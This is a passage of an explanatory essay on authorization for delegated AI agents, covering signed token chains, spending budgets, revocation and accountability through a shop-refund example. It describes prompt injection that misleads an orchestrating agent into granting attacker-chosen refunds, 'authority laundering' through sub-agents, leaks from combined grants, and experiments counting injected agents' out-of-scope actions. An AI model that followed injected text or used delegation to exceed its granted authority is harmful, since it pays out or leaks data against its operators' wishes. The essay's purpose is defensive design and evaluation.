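The best argument for letting the orchestrating agent narrow its own token was that it has read the complaint and can work out what the sub-agent needs. But reading the complaint also makes it the agent most exposed to manipulation by the complaint's author. If the text misleads it into concluding that the shop owes customer C-2077 $500, it will sign a child token for exactly that amount. The token's signature, hash, depth and expiry are all correct, and its limit is no higher than the root's, so the payment service pays without any error by the sub-agent.

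Niyikiza also acknowledges that the enforcement point relies on every holder in the chain to narrow its token sensibly. A misled holder can choose limits that suit an attacker without breaking any rule. A chain therefore contains a misled agent only within limits that somebody set before the attack reached it. For the sub-agent that means $50 at a time for one customer, and for the orchestrating agent $500 at a time for anyone.

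Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that an agent should not set such limits itself. Older capability systems trusted holders to narrow their own authority, but Noyan gives the job to a trusted component outside the agent, a separate language model that reads the task description. A server could look up the order and find that C-2077 is owed nothing, but one that grants whatever the agent requests would be no safer than a chain.

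The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (2026) recommends that a more predictable component hold an agent's keys and use them on the agent's behalf, because a clever prompt can extract a secret from an agent. That component could also compare each proposed child token with the order database before signing it, which would give the shop something close to a small local issuer.

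### Twenty children and one budget

A limit of $500 per refund caps each payment but not the total. If the orchestrating agent signs twenty child tokens for $50 each and every sub-agent makes one refund, the shop pays out $1,000. Each chain is valid because $50 is less than $500, and nothing requires the payment service to count the other nineteen.

More handovers and repeated refunds multiply the total. If each agent creates *f* children over *k* handovers, and each agent at the end makes *r* refunds of *L* dollars, the shop pays

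total = fᵏ × r × L

With twenty children per agent, a second handover produces 400 sub-agents and $20,000 in refunds. Even one sub-agent could pay out $15,000 (300 × $50) by issuing one refund per second for the five minutes its token lasts. All of that would go to customer C-1042, but this restriction offers little protection if she wrote the malicious text.

Asor notes that his token format doesn't limit the number of children and leaves that limit to "the issuing infrastructure". In a signed chain, however, the agents issue the children themselves. The component that holds an agent's key could count the children that agent issues, but not the grandchildren that other agents issue.

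Adding a total to the token doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the root has a budget *B* of $500 and each child has a budget *bᵢ*. Comparing each child with its parent establishes that

bᵢ ≤ B, for every child

but the shop needs

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Twenty $50 budgets each satisfy the first line, but together they total $1,000, twice what the second allows. The payment service can't calculate the sum from the chain it receives, because the other children appear only in other chains.

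To enforce the total, the service must keep a running count of everything spent under the root token, so that it can refuse the eleventh $50 refund. If the service runs on several machines, they must share that count. If agents have spent $450 and two machines read this figure at the same moment, each could approve another $50, bringing the total to $550. Every refund therefore has to check and update one record in a single step, which requires an online service of some kind.

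This is still much less than an authorization server, since the counter doesn't determine who may delegate to whom, and a payment service needs a ledger anyway. Sharing the counter becomes harder when the same $500 also covers vouchers from another company, because both companies must report to it. The shop could avoid sharing by dividing the budget into $100 for each of five machines. Each machine could keep its own count, even offline, but one with $20 left couldn't issue a $42 refund even if the others had hundreds of dollars unspent.

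### Two harmless grants

An agent can also cause harm by combining permissions from different sources. AEGIS's *AIAM-1* (2026), a firm's early draft of its own specification, describes this as the most important way delegation can fail. In its example, a security team's coordinating agent lets a forensics agent read the network records of one computer. The forensics agent has separate permission to send data to internal services. It reads the records and sends them to an internal service that forwards them outside the company. Its grants allow both steps, but the coordinating agent never authorized the leak and may not know it is possible.

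Narrowing the first grant further wouldn't help much, because the permission to send data never passed through that chain. An agent can also exploit this gap deliberately by delegating to a sub-agent whose own rights are broader, which AEGIS calls authority laundering. AEGIS says systems should evaluate the combined action. That requires a component with records of both grants and of what the agent has read. An enforcement point that checks one chain for one request has neither set of records.

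A company could instead ban dangerous combinations in advance, and Noyan tested such rules on a fictional company's policy. The rules added no measurable protection on top of his main method. Without that method, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions available to three departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. He concludes that rules about combinations need finer permissions and must operate while the agent is running.

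A central record of every delegation seems like a better remedy, and Ibrahim and Li (2026), of Huawei, propose one in *Overlaying Governance*. Their system stores delegations as links in a graph instead of in tokens. An agent may open a document only if a chain of valid delegations leads back to a person who may open it, and only if the agent has an active session in the right part of the organization. They prove that the system never authorizes an agent unless both conditions hold.

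In the paper's example, a document tells an agent to push a company's code to production. The agent that reads it has permission only to read documents, so its attempt fails, provided every access passes through a checkpoint. But the planning agent may separately give a coding agent access to the code. If the reading agent repeated the malicious instruction and the planning agent believed it, the coding agent could still push the code to production without contradicting the proof.

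The proof also guarantees only that some authorized person is behind each permission. The check includes the agent, the permission and the resource, but not the person the agent is working for. If Alice and Bob both delegated to one agent in the same part of the organization, the agent could, while working for Alice, open a file that only Bob may read. This would be the confused deputy problem again, despite the complete record. Ibrahim and Li's experiments measure speed, with median checks under 7 milliseconds, but don't test attacks or task success.

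### Theorems about leaking rights

In the 1970s, computer scientists were already studying whether anyone can predict where rights will end up. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models access control as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands check certain cells, then add or remove rights, rows or columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't have it before.

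"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every access-control system in its model, whether a given right can leak. The commands in these systems can imitate any computer program, so such an algorithm would also have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible. An algorithm does exist for systems in which each command makes only one basic change.

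Lipton and Snyder (1977) studied a simpler model, take-grant, in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*. One party can take rights from another or grant rights to it if a link between them allows this, and parties can also create new parties. An algorithm can quickly determine whether a right can reach a particular party. If everyone cooperates, the right can travel along any unbroken path of take and grant links, whichever way the links point.

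A question with no general answer can still be easy for a particular system, so the 1976 theorem doesn't show that signed chains are unpredictable. Under the subset rule, no descendant of a token for refunds up to $500 can authorize a $501 refund or the deletion of an account, however many agents join the chain. Prediction could become difficult again if designers added flexible rules, such as approvals that unlock further grants depending on earlier ones.

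The take-grant result is closer to what agents do in practice. DIF points out that a holder who may not delegate can still make requests on someone else's behalf or share its key. A depth limit therefore restricts the length of the recorded chain but can't stop an agent from acting for others. Both theorems also deal with who can obtain a right, and don't cover an agent that misuses a right it was supposed to have, such as by paying the same refund twice.

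### Turning a task into limits

Narrow tokens also require someone to work out which permissions a task needs. To test how well software can do this, Noyan wrote 600 task descriptions for a fictional company and labelled each with the permissions it required from a list of fifteen. He trained a small language model on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. It granted at least one unnecessary permission on 23% of the test tasks and withheld a necessary one on 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model that was given only six examples, granted an unnecessary permission on 42% and withheld a necessary one on 11%.

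Noyan decided beforehand that a deployable system should withhold a necessary permission on fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90. None of the twelve configurations he reports for the two models met both conditions. Choosing among fifteen permissions such as "read the database" is also far easier than working out a limit of $50 for one customer.

Imperfect limits may still be worth having. Noyan weighted permissions by risk and compared his system with one that grants everything. Limits based on an employee's department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure, and adding limits for each task raised this to 84.4%. These figures measure permissions removed, including some that the tasks needed, and he ran no live attacks. He also warns that an attacker who can alter the task description can get the software to grant too much access.

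Vague requests are another obstacle. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) reports that PAuth, a system that derives limits from the wording of a task, authorized all 100 tasks in a carefully worded set without asking the user, but only 71 with the original wording. All 634 malicious calls in the test produced a permission prompt, but a prompt protects users only if they refuse, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command.

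Other researchers try to set the limits automatically or improve the agent's own judgement. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes a design in which software infers limits from a request and an orchestrating agent then narrows a macaroon for each sub-agent. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use no more authority than a task requires. In a study of 400 tasks, the training reduced the rate of excess authority by 7 percentage points. They regard it as a supplement to permission checks rather than a replacement.

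### Tests on misled agents

Hagverdiyev provides the clearest evidence on what narrow tokens do after an agent has been misled. He gave five small language models 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and each scenario included malicious text. He recorded the request a model made after reading the text, then sent that request to the service with a broad token and again with tokens limited to the task. Any difference in the outcome therefore came from the permissions, not from the model choosing differently.

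The models chose an action outside their task 2,054 times in 6,393 attempts. With the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of these requests, and the rest failed for other reasons. With the narrow tokens, it carried out none of them and refused no legitimate requests. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of token. The experiment didn't measure whether they finished the job correctly.

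Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly enforced limit should produce zero. He also supplied the limits himself, so the experiment did not test how to work them out. The tokens did not come from agents that had narrowed their own authority, so the result supports narrow grants in general but provides little evidence about signed chains. In an earlier trial, a narrow token let through a duplicate of a legitimate payment. A follow-up with a counter never reached the point of refusing a payment, so it didn't show how much counting would help.

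He also ran a small test on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how well agents do useful work and resist attacks. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad tokens and in none of 24 with narrow ones. But the agent completed the user's task in only five of the broad-token runs and six of the narrow-token runs, so the test can't show whether narrow tokens would interfere with a competent agent.

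Other defences give less clear-cut results. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a fixed check before each action cut the success rate of 117 attacks from 98.3% to 43.6%. Another version of the system completed 48 of 54 ordinary tasks, once the researchers corrected for five harmless operations it had wrongly blocked. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a system of mandatory rules completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, whereas a rival design that isolates tools lost up to 34%. Protection doesn't necessarily make agents less useful, but its effect on usefulness evidently varies a great deal by design.

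*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that deals more directly with the orchestrating agent that reads a malicious complaint. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tags each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks these tags against a policy before each tool call.

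A complaint therefore can't make the software send C-2077 a refund that wasn't in the program. It could still supply a false amount, unless the policy rejects amounts from that source. The tags also help with combined grants, because the software can recognise restricted network records when the program tries to send them elsewhere. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone still has to write the policies. The software also has to follow data through the whole job, and a payment service can't do that from a chain of tokens.

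### Bounded damage

Supporters of narrow tokens can accept most of these objections, because their aim is to limit the damage. Niyikiza says only that a compromised sub-agent can't exceed the scope of its token, and Hagverdiyev treats such limits as a minimum to which other defences are added. The PocketOS deletion illustrates why this aim is reasonable.

But the shop still has to work out how large the damage could be. For refunds, that depends on the $50 limit, the number of payments and the number of sub-agents. Without a counter, only the expiry date limits how many payments and sub-agents there can be. For confidential records, a single permitted read can cause the entire loss, and an expiry date can't undo it.

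A fair test of letting agents narrow their own tokens would put the malicious text where the orchestrating agent reads it before signing anything. It would run the same jobs with broad tokens, with limits the agent chooses, and with limits set by a server that can consult the order records. The attackers should know the limits and try to profit within them. The experimenters should record how much money is lost and how many correct refunds are completed. If the shop lost nearly as much under the agent's limits as with broad tokens, signed chains would protect it only from mistakes further down the chain. If it lost about as little as under the server's limits, it could safely let the agent narrow its own tokens.

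## How authority is withdrawn after it has been passed on

At 12:13 the manager finds out that the sub-agent with the $50 token has been paying the wrong people, and cancels the token. The payment service keeps making refunds because it checks chains against a stored public key, without contacting a server that could report the cancellation. Revocation, the withdrawal of authority before it expires, shows the tradeoff between the two models most clearly. A verifier that never has to contact a server can work through a network failure, but it may accept a grant that someone has withdrawn. Asor writes that his signed chains and Sweeney's delegation server differ only in "whether a server is in the path".

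Withdrawing authority quickly requires checking that it is still in force each time an agent uses it, whoever produced the token. Having an issuer at every handover isn't enough by itself. If the payment service checks only the signature and expiry of the authorization server's tokens, it will still miss a cancellation.

### Letting tokens run out

The simplest method is to wait for the token to expire. If tokens have the short lifetimes that Asor recommends, people should rarely have to cancel one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published a design in which a broker issues tokens that last five minutes by default. An agent with a longer task renews its token before it expires, but only a limited number of times and with the same or narrower scope.

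Expiry withdraws authority only if whoever controls renewal knows about the problem. The broker can refuse to renew a token for an agent that the manager has reported. In a signed chain, the orchestrating agent renews the sub-agent's token and may not know about the problem. If a malicious complaint has misled the orchestrating agent, that agent can keep signing five-minute tokens until its own hour-long root token expires.

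Narrowing a token to create a child leaves the broader parent valid, so the orchestrating agent can still refund up to $500 to anyone. The manager can cancel just the child token if only the sub-agent is faulty and the orchestrating agent doesn't sign a replacement. If the orchestrating agent is at fault, the manager has to cancel the root token, which also stops every other sub-agent working under it.

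Neither proof of possession nor the hash in the child token removes any authority from the parent token's holder. Asor calls for short lifetimes and status lists when a parent token must stop working immediately, although both take time to work.

### Status lists

A status list is a file with an entry for each token, and each token contains the location of its entry. At one bit per token, a list of a million tokens is 125 kilobytes before compression. The payment service downloads the list from time to time and can check its copy without a network connection.

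When a payment service receives a signed chain, it looks up every token in the chain on the revocation list. Cancelling the root token therefore stops every token below it, including those for sub-agents the manager doesn't know about. Token exchange doesn't guarantee this, because the standard doesn't link a new token to the old one.

However, Asor makes the reference to a list optional. If a token has no such reference, the only way to cancel it through a list is to cancel a token above it. He also does not specify who runs the list for tokens that agents sign themselves. If the orchestrating agent had to ask the shop's server for an entry each time, the handover would need a server after all. The server could avoid this by giving the agent a block of unused entries in advance.

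A copy of the list also goes out of date. Asor acknowledges that an enforcement point may honour a cancelled token until it fetches the next update, and requires each deployment to document that delay. AgentEnvelope has the same limitation, because a service that works offline can learn of a cancellation only from a fresh copy of the public record.

### Refusing a whole tree at once

Sweeney's delegation server makes every call itself, so it can refuse a token soon after someone cancels it. Sweeney requires the server to stop the cancelled token within one second and all tokens derived from it within five. The server must also return an error for any request in progress, log the cancellation and report how many tokens it stopped. He considers slower methods unacceptable for agents that a hostile prompt can turn against their users.

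These times are requirements in a draft, not measurements. Five seconds also seems longer than necessary, because a server that looked up a token's ancestors on every request could refuse the whole tree immediately. If the server has already sent the refund request to the payment provider, the customer may get the money even though the agent gets an error.

Refusing a whole tree can also stop legitimate work. Suppose the complaints job and the product recall share a translation agent. If the manager cancels the complaints job and the server blocks every agent that took part in it, the recall loses its translator. *VERA* (2026) defines more precisely which agents should lose authority. Let *G* be the record of all delegations, *R* the delegations that someone withdraws, and reach(*G*) the agents that have an unbroken path from a root. The agents to stop are

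S = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

which means those that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. The translation agent still has a path through the recall job, so it isn't in *S*. The formula assumes that one valid path is enough. A company that required approval from two departments would need a different calculation.

### A forwarder with a switch

Programmers who worked with capabilities faced this problem long before AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder had pointed out that a user can't easily find everyone who holds a copy of a capability, and critics concluded that nobody could take one back. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this conclusion the "Irrevocability Myth" in *Capability Myths Demolished*.

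The usual solution is a forwarder, a small program that holds the real capability and passes requests on. The manager gives the orchestrating agent access to the forwarder instead of the payment service, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. If the agent shares its access with sub-agents, their requests go through the same forwarder, so the manager can stop them all without having to find them. The orchestrating agent can also put a second forwarder in front of a sub-agent and keep the switch for that one itself.

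Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, explain why theorists had "proven" that capability systems couldn't revoke access. The proofs covered only who held access to what, and left out the behaviour of the programs in between. When the manager turns off the forwarder, the agent still has access to it, but the forwarder no longer does anything. The method isn't tied to one kind of token. In the mailing-list thread *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026), Karp writes that forwarders, which he calls caretakers, are an option for any capability system.

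In Asor's terms, a forwarder puts a server in the path, but this server is much simpler than Sweeney's because it doesn't decide who may delegate to whom or keep a record of every agent. It could run inside the payment service, where it would add no network call to a refund. But the manager's instruction still has to reach the forwarder, and a large service may run forwarders on many machines.

### How many actions get through

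A simple formula compares these methods. Let *r* be the number of actions per second, *L* the remaining lifetime of the token and *D* the delay before the enforcement point learns of the withdrawal. Then

actions after withdrawal ≤ r × min(L, D)

because the actions stop when the token expires or when the news arrives, whichever happens sooner. The table assumes ten actions a second.

| Method | How long actions can continue | Actions allowed |
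|---|---|---|
| Delegation server, cancelled token | 1 second (Sweeney's limit) | 10 |
| Delegation server, tokens below it | 5 seconds (Sweeney's limit) | 50 |
| Status list that takes a minute to update | 60 seconds | 600 |
| Five-minute token, no list | 300 seconds | 3,000 |
| Root token with 50 minutes left, no list | 3,000 seconds | 30,000 |

The last row applies when someone has misled the orchestrating agent, since it can keep renewing its sub-agents' tokens. The rate must also include the actions of every agent that depends on the withdrawn token. Twenty sub-agents that each take ten actions a second could take 12,000 actions during a one-minute delay.

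Parakhin (2026), who works at the identity services company Okta, makes a similar estimate in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*. A 60-second delay hardly matters for a person, but it allows about 6,000 unauthorized calls from software that makes 100 calls per time step, and about 600,000 at the scale of a large cloud service. These are all upper limits, and a real refund agent would soon run out of plausible orders. A shop can also reduce *r* directly. If the payment service limits each agent to one refund every ten seconds, a one-minute delay allows six refunds.

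### When the cancellation doesn't arrive

The formula is useful only if *D* has a known maximum. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when part of the network fails after a cancellation appears to have succeeded. The test used 16 machines, including eight gateways that checked agents' calls to tools. An identity server sent each cancellation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways.

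The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers stored and confirmed the cancellation, so everything looked normal from the sender's side. But the four isolated gateways received 112 of the 225 calls and accepted all of them, and each of those calls changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds on each of two separately built systems. After the link was restored, the gateways refused all 225 calls. About half the calls were accepted because the researchers had isolated half the gateways, so that share doesn't indicate how often such failures happen in practice.

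A smaller test used a live AI agent that could react to each result. When the cancellation reached the gateway, the agent made 31 further calls and the gateway refused them all. When the cancellation didn't reach the gateway, the agent made 344 calls, 145 of which changed something. The agent completed only 4 of its 60 tasks correctly, so the test is better evidence about the gateways than about how a competent agent would behave.

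In this failure, *D* has no upper limit, and expiry is the only part of the formula that still stops the isolated gateways. Liu and colleagues propose reporting a withdrawal as complete only when every listed gateway has confirmed it and a separate check has found no further effects during a set period. For high-impact work, they suggest either pausing new calls until the confirmations arrive or sending each call through a live check.

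*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a scheme that doesn't need to deliver a cancellation. A sub-agent's credential works only while its parent keeps sending regular signals, or heartbeats. A verifier can check this with just a stored key and a clock. However, a crashed parent or a broken link also stops legitimate work, and a misled parent can keep its sub-agent authorized by continuing to send heartbeats. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) notes that the limit on how long a cut-off sub-agent can continue depends on assumptions about timing and keys. For example, a verifier whose clock runs slow would accept old heartbeats for too long.

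### Work that is already queued

A request can start work that continues after its token becomes invalid. Suppose that at 12:15 the orchestrating agent sends the payment service a request to make thirty refunds overnight. The service checks the chain and puts the refunds in a queue. At 12:30 the manager cancels the root token. The service will refuse new requests that depend on it, but may not check the token again when it runs the queue at midnight. If it doesn't, neither the cancellation nor the token's expiry at 1:00 will stop the refunds.

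Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what a system needs to prove before it can say that a cancelled root grant will cause nothing more. They call this condition root-scoped quiescence. In their procedure, services have to account for everything that still depends on the grant:

1. The root issuer records a "cut", which retires the grant. It creates no further authority under that grant.
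2. Each service sets a "fence", a point in its own log after which it refuses any action that relies on the retired grant.
3. Each service lists whatever could still act under the grant, such as queued jobs, timers and other credentials, and closes each item. It signs a receipt for any relevant action that it accepted before the fence.
4. A coordinator matches the messages that services sent one another before the cut. Each message must have exactly one outcome: the recipient accepted it, a fence blocked it or it expired.
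5. A verifier examines the signed reports and issues a certificate if they are complete and agree.

The cut alone wouldn't stop the overnight refunds, because the queue already has the authority to make them. The payment service's fence stops any refunds that the service hasn't yet committed to making. The coordinator has to match messages because two services can each correctly report having no work left while a job is travelling between them.

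The verifier returns one of three answers: "quiescent" if the certificate is justified, "not quiescent" if the verifier has found live work, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. It never counts a missing report as a success, however long it has waited.

When one grant is withdrawn, shared work can continue under another. Suppose a translation serves both a complaints job and a recall, and the complaints job loses its authority. If either job is enough to authorize the translation, the system can reapprove the remaining work under the recall, but it must not change the operation or widen its effects. If the translation needs authority from both jobs, it has to stop.

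Zhu and Wang prove that, under nine assumptions, a certificate is never false. This means that once each service has set its fence, no listed service will accept another action under the retired grant, and every relevant action it accepted earlier has a receipt. They also prove that some systems can't provide this assurance. If a service can neither list its pending jobs nor block them, a verifier can't tell from outside whether no jobs remain or a delayed one has yet to run. It must either risk issuing a false certificate or always refuse to issue one, even when no jobs remain.

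The procedure relies on demanding assumptions. The system must have a complete list of the services and routes that jobs under the grant could reach, every job must record which grant it relies on, and every fence must work. The procedure is sure to finish under two further assumptions, mainly that services eventually respond and messages eventually reach an outcome. If the payment provider stays offline, for example, the shop gets no certificate.

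The theorem assumes that every delegation passes through the root issuer, which checks that the grant is still current. It therefore doesn't cover the signed chains that Niyikiza and Asor propose, in which an agent can sign a child token offline. A fence could still block such a chain, because the chain contains the retired root token. But the proof also requires a full account of the work that agents handed over before the cut, and the issuer can't supply one if agents delegate without going through it.

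Even a valid certificate doesn't reverse what the service has already done or committed to. If the service committed to a refund before its fence, the refund still goes ahead, and recovering the money is a separate task that needs its own authority.

Zhu and Wang tested the logic on a small set of 17 cases, and their software produced the expected outcome in all of them. In the most informative cases, a worker process had already scheduled an action before the software tried to stop it. The action still went through in the two cases where the software only cancelled the task and in the one where it used a cut without a fence. A cut and a fence together blocked the action in both basic cases, after a restart, and when a process tried to use outdated records. A separately written checker matched the software's results in all 17 cases and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately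 falsified.

The tests used harmless records on a local system and no outside services. They show that the software follows the rules in these cases, but not how long the procedure would take or whether real payment and email companies could supply the required reports.

### Choosing between expiry and a live check

Supporters of signed chains can reply that most work tolerates a minute's delay in withdrawal, whereas a live check makes every action wait for a server and stops them all if the server fails. They can also combine the methods. The payment service could accept chains offline for small refunds and contact a server for large ones. Asor suggests using Sweeney's server where withdrawal must be synchronous, meaning it takes effect without waiting for a list to update.

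Sweeney's side can reply that an attacker will use whatever time is available, and that 600 payments are too many to lose. Tokens that expire soon enough to prevent this must be renewed often, which again requires a server.

With live checks, an agent that takes *r* actions a second contacts the server *r* times a second. With tokens that last *L* seconds and are renewed by the server, it makes contact once every *L* seconds, so each renewal replaces *r* × *L* live checks. But *r* × *L* is also the largest number of actions that can get through after a withdrawal. For example, an agent that takes ten actions a second with five-second tokens contacts the server once every five seconds instead of fifty times, but could take up to fifty unwanted actions after its authority is withdrawn.

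Expiry therefore suits fast work in which each action is low-risk or easy to undo, such as looking up prices. Live checks suit slow, high-risk actions. An agent that makes one large payment a minute would have to renew a five-second token twelve times per payment, so checking each payment would be safer and less work for the server. A warehouse lock without a network connection must rely on expiry. If a robot opens a cage once a minute with a ten-minute token, the robot can open the cage about ten more times after the manager withdraws permission.

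A shop could settle the remaining cases by cancelling test grants during normal work while some of its enforcement points are disconnected. It would measure the time from each cancellation to the last action that any enforcement point accepted, and count the queued jobs that still ran after the cancellation. It would then compare the cost of these late actions with the cost of legitimate refunds that failed because a live check was unavailable.

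It should also measure how long people take to notice a problem. If an agent makes ten bad requests a second and the manager takes ten minutes to cancel its token, the agent has already made 6,000. If the cancellation then takes a minute to take effect, the agent makes 600 more. Cutting that minute to one second would prevent less than a tenth of the bad requests. Faster withdrawal matters much more when software detects the problem and cancels the token automatically. Even automatic cancellation might have been too late at PocketOS, where a single request deleted the database in nine seconds.

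## What a valid chain cannot prove

Revocation works only if somebody decides to withdraw a grant, but a grant can be wrong without anyone noticing, and its chain will still verify. Suppose the shop's owner lets the manager approve refunds of up to $300, but the manager obtains a root token that allows $500. The payment service will accept a $450 refund that the manager had no right to approve. Or suppose the limit is correct, but the customer withdraws her complaint just after the sub-agent receives its token. The service will still accept the refund, although there is no longer a reason to pay it.

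The payment service can't tell from signatures, hashes and limits whether the person who made the first grant was entitled to make it, or whether the refund still makes sense when the sub-agent requests it.

### A root key and the right to use it

In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early Decentralized Identity Foundation draft, Bucci and Lu trace authority to roles, contracts, legal instruments and statutes. They hold that an automated system has no authority of its own and can only use authority granted by a person or organization with the right to act. A root key represents that right but doesn't prove that its holder has it. The payment service relies on whoever set up its list of trusted keys to have checked that each holder does.

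Bucci and colleagues describe an AI agent and a person who wrote an Internet-Draft together and submitted it through an open GitHub process without the working group's authorization. The access records showed a valid contributor, which hid the missing authorization. An automated Slack message revealed the submission.

A first grant that is too broad causes a similar problem. If the manager types $5,000 instead of $500, a $4,000 child token is valid. The orchestrating agent may still choose a $50 limit for its sub-agent, but nothing in the chain limits the orchestrating agent itself to $500. The payment service could catch the error with its own limit on refunds. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) describes a design for organizations that analyse one another's data without pooling it. The design leaves room for such limits, since a service can accept a token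 and still refuse the request under its own rules.

A stolen root key does more damage than a stolen sub-agent's key, because the thief can sign a new root token for any amount and any period. Once the payment service learns of the theft, it can stop trusting the key, but that also invalidates every legitimate chain below it until the issuer signs new root tokens with a new key.

Recovery takes more work in AgentEnvelope, which computes all its keys from the customer's root secret. A thief with that secret and the public records could work out the private key for every existing action. Replacing the root changes all those keys and their addresses, and the customer then has to replace all the records.

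### Who holds the root

Fenoglio and Treleaven give each organization its own root key, which they would keep in a protected area of a computer's hardware. They treat anyone who can prove control of the key as having authority. This lets a hospital check another hospital's request without asking a central body, but a thief who controls the key can supply the same proof. Their prototype can replace an organization's key, but it can't yet cancel a single grant before it expires.

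McPhillips's AgentEnvelope gives the root to the customer, who then has to protect it. A small business may do this less well than a specialist. An individual draft on delegation receipts, submitted to the IETF, gives the root to the user. Before the agent starts, the user signs a record of its limits and publishes it to a log that nobody can later edit. This is meant to reduce reliance on the company that operates the agent.

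In the *PCM* protocol (Ghosh, 2026), by contrast, a named person approves the first grant but doesn't hold the key. A separate service that the agents cannot control does all the signing.

| Holder of the root key | What a thief with the key could do |
|---|---|
| An organization | Sign grants in the organization's name |
| A customer using AgentEnvelope | Compute the private keys for all the customer's actions |
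| A user who signs delegation receipts | Sign limits for agents in the user's name |
| PCM's signing service | Sign grants in the name of anyone the service covers |

### A person approves the exact terms

Ghosh, of Cygnux Labs, published PCM in October 2026. It lets agents attach evidence to the messages they send one another. In the paper's main example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81 and states that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for that order. The signing service keeps a log of what each agent does and signs the agents' messages. It creates a root grant as follows:

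1. An agent proposes a grant. The proposal specifies who will receive it, what kind of request it allows, the limits, the expiry time and whether the recipient may delegate.
2. The service asks a person listed in its settings to approve those exact terms. An agent cannot approve, and neither can the recipient or the person whose own agent is asking.
3. If the person approves, the service signs one root grant, which lasts 24 hours at most.

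If the service's rules never call for a person's approval, it cannot create any root grants.

The exact terms matter because agents choose the names of their own requests. An agent could ask to read a file, call that request "refund-81-approved" and later present the approval as permission for a refund. In an early round of tests, a receiving agent accepted a $50 refund request based on an approval for $5. Ghosh then added a check that the approval covers the request.

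Narrower grants need no further approval. An agent that may delegate asks the service for a child grant, which the service signs if the grant is no broader than its parent and expires no later. The service applies a fixed rule, like Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor program. With PCM, agents don't have to wait for a person at each handover, but they still need to reach a server. Only the receiving agent can do its checks offline.

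A person may also give more considered answers when asked once a day about a whole job than when asked about every refund, as the rejected plans in Claude Code suggest.

PCM has no revocation, so if Alice approves a 24-hour grant at 9:00 and regrets it at 9:05, the grant stays valid until the next morning. The service can refuse to sign messages for an agent it has put on hold, but other agents with children of the same grant could continue.

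The receiving agent also learns of Alice's approval only from the signing service. Someone who stole the service's key could forge a grant in her name, and the 24-hour limit would not apply, because the receiver cannot check how long a grant was meant to last. Independent witnesses can help expose a forged log, but they don't sign grants or messages. Ghosh accepts that a receiver can confirm that the service signed something but cannot confirm that it should have.

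A genuine approval from Alice doesn't prove that she is allowed to approve refunds. The receiving agent gets her name and has to check it against a list of approvers and their limits. Someone must maintain that list and update it when Alice changes jobs.

### Who answers for a bad refund

After a bad refund, the signatures can show that the manager's root token allowed $500, that the orchestrating agent's key signed a $50 limit and that the sub-agent's key signed the request. They can't show who was using those keys or who should bear the loss. Depending on employment terms, contracts and law, the loss could fall on the manager, the shop, the company that supplied the agent or the payment provider.

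Bucci and colleagues point out that people can sanction the person or institution behind an agent but not the agent itself. They think some systems could borrow a rule from human organizations under which people answer for what their delegates do unless they can meaningfully assign the responsibility to someone else. Under that rule, the shop would answer for the sub-agent's refund unless, for example, its contract with the supplier made the supplier responsible. A token can record who delegated to whom, but the parties or the law must adopt the rule.

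Bucci and Lu note that the value of records as evidence depends on how an organization creates, protects, keeps and shares them. If three managers use the same key, its signature can't show which of them approved the grant.

The records must also connect the permission to the action. Bucci and colleagues describe a system in which the permission and the request to use it had separate signatures, and an attacker attached a different request to valid permissions. The remedy was a single signature over both documents.

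### Facts that stop being true

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real runs of the software, 712 of which were false in some way. PCM accepted ten of the false ones, and all ten cited something that had been true but no longer was. In five of them, software tests had passed but then failed after the code changed. In the other five, an agent had written a file and later overwritten it. Ghosh designed both PCM and the false messages, so PCM might accept other kinds of false message more often.

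A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing evidence that is above a certain age or that predates the last change it knows about. Ghosh also plans a version in which the sender must disclose every log entry since the event it cites, so the receiver would see the failed tests. Each disclosed entry would add about one kilobyte.

Authority that was valid when someone granted it can lose its basis before an agent uses it. Bucci and colleagues class this with "time-of-check to time-of-use" faults, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on the result. They therefore treat authority as dependent on current conditions, including the condition of the person who granted it.

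### The trolley at bay 7

In McPhillips's warehouse example, a robot has a signed order to collect trolley 4 from bay 7. Someone moves the trolley to bay 4. The signature is still valid because it depends on the text of the order and the key, neither of which has changed.

The second version of AgentEnvelope adds a legitimacy check for such cases. A separate evaluator keeps a record of what the order assumes, here that trolley 4 is at bay 7, along with the relevant policy and evidence. McPhillips's sample records give these times:

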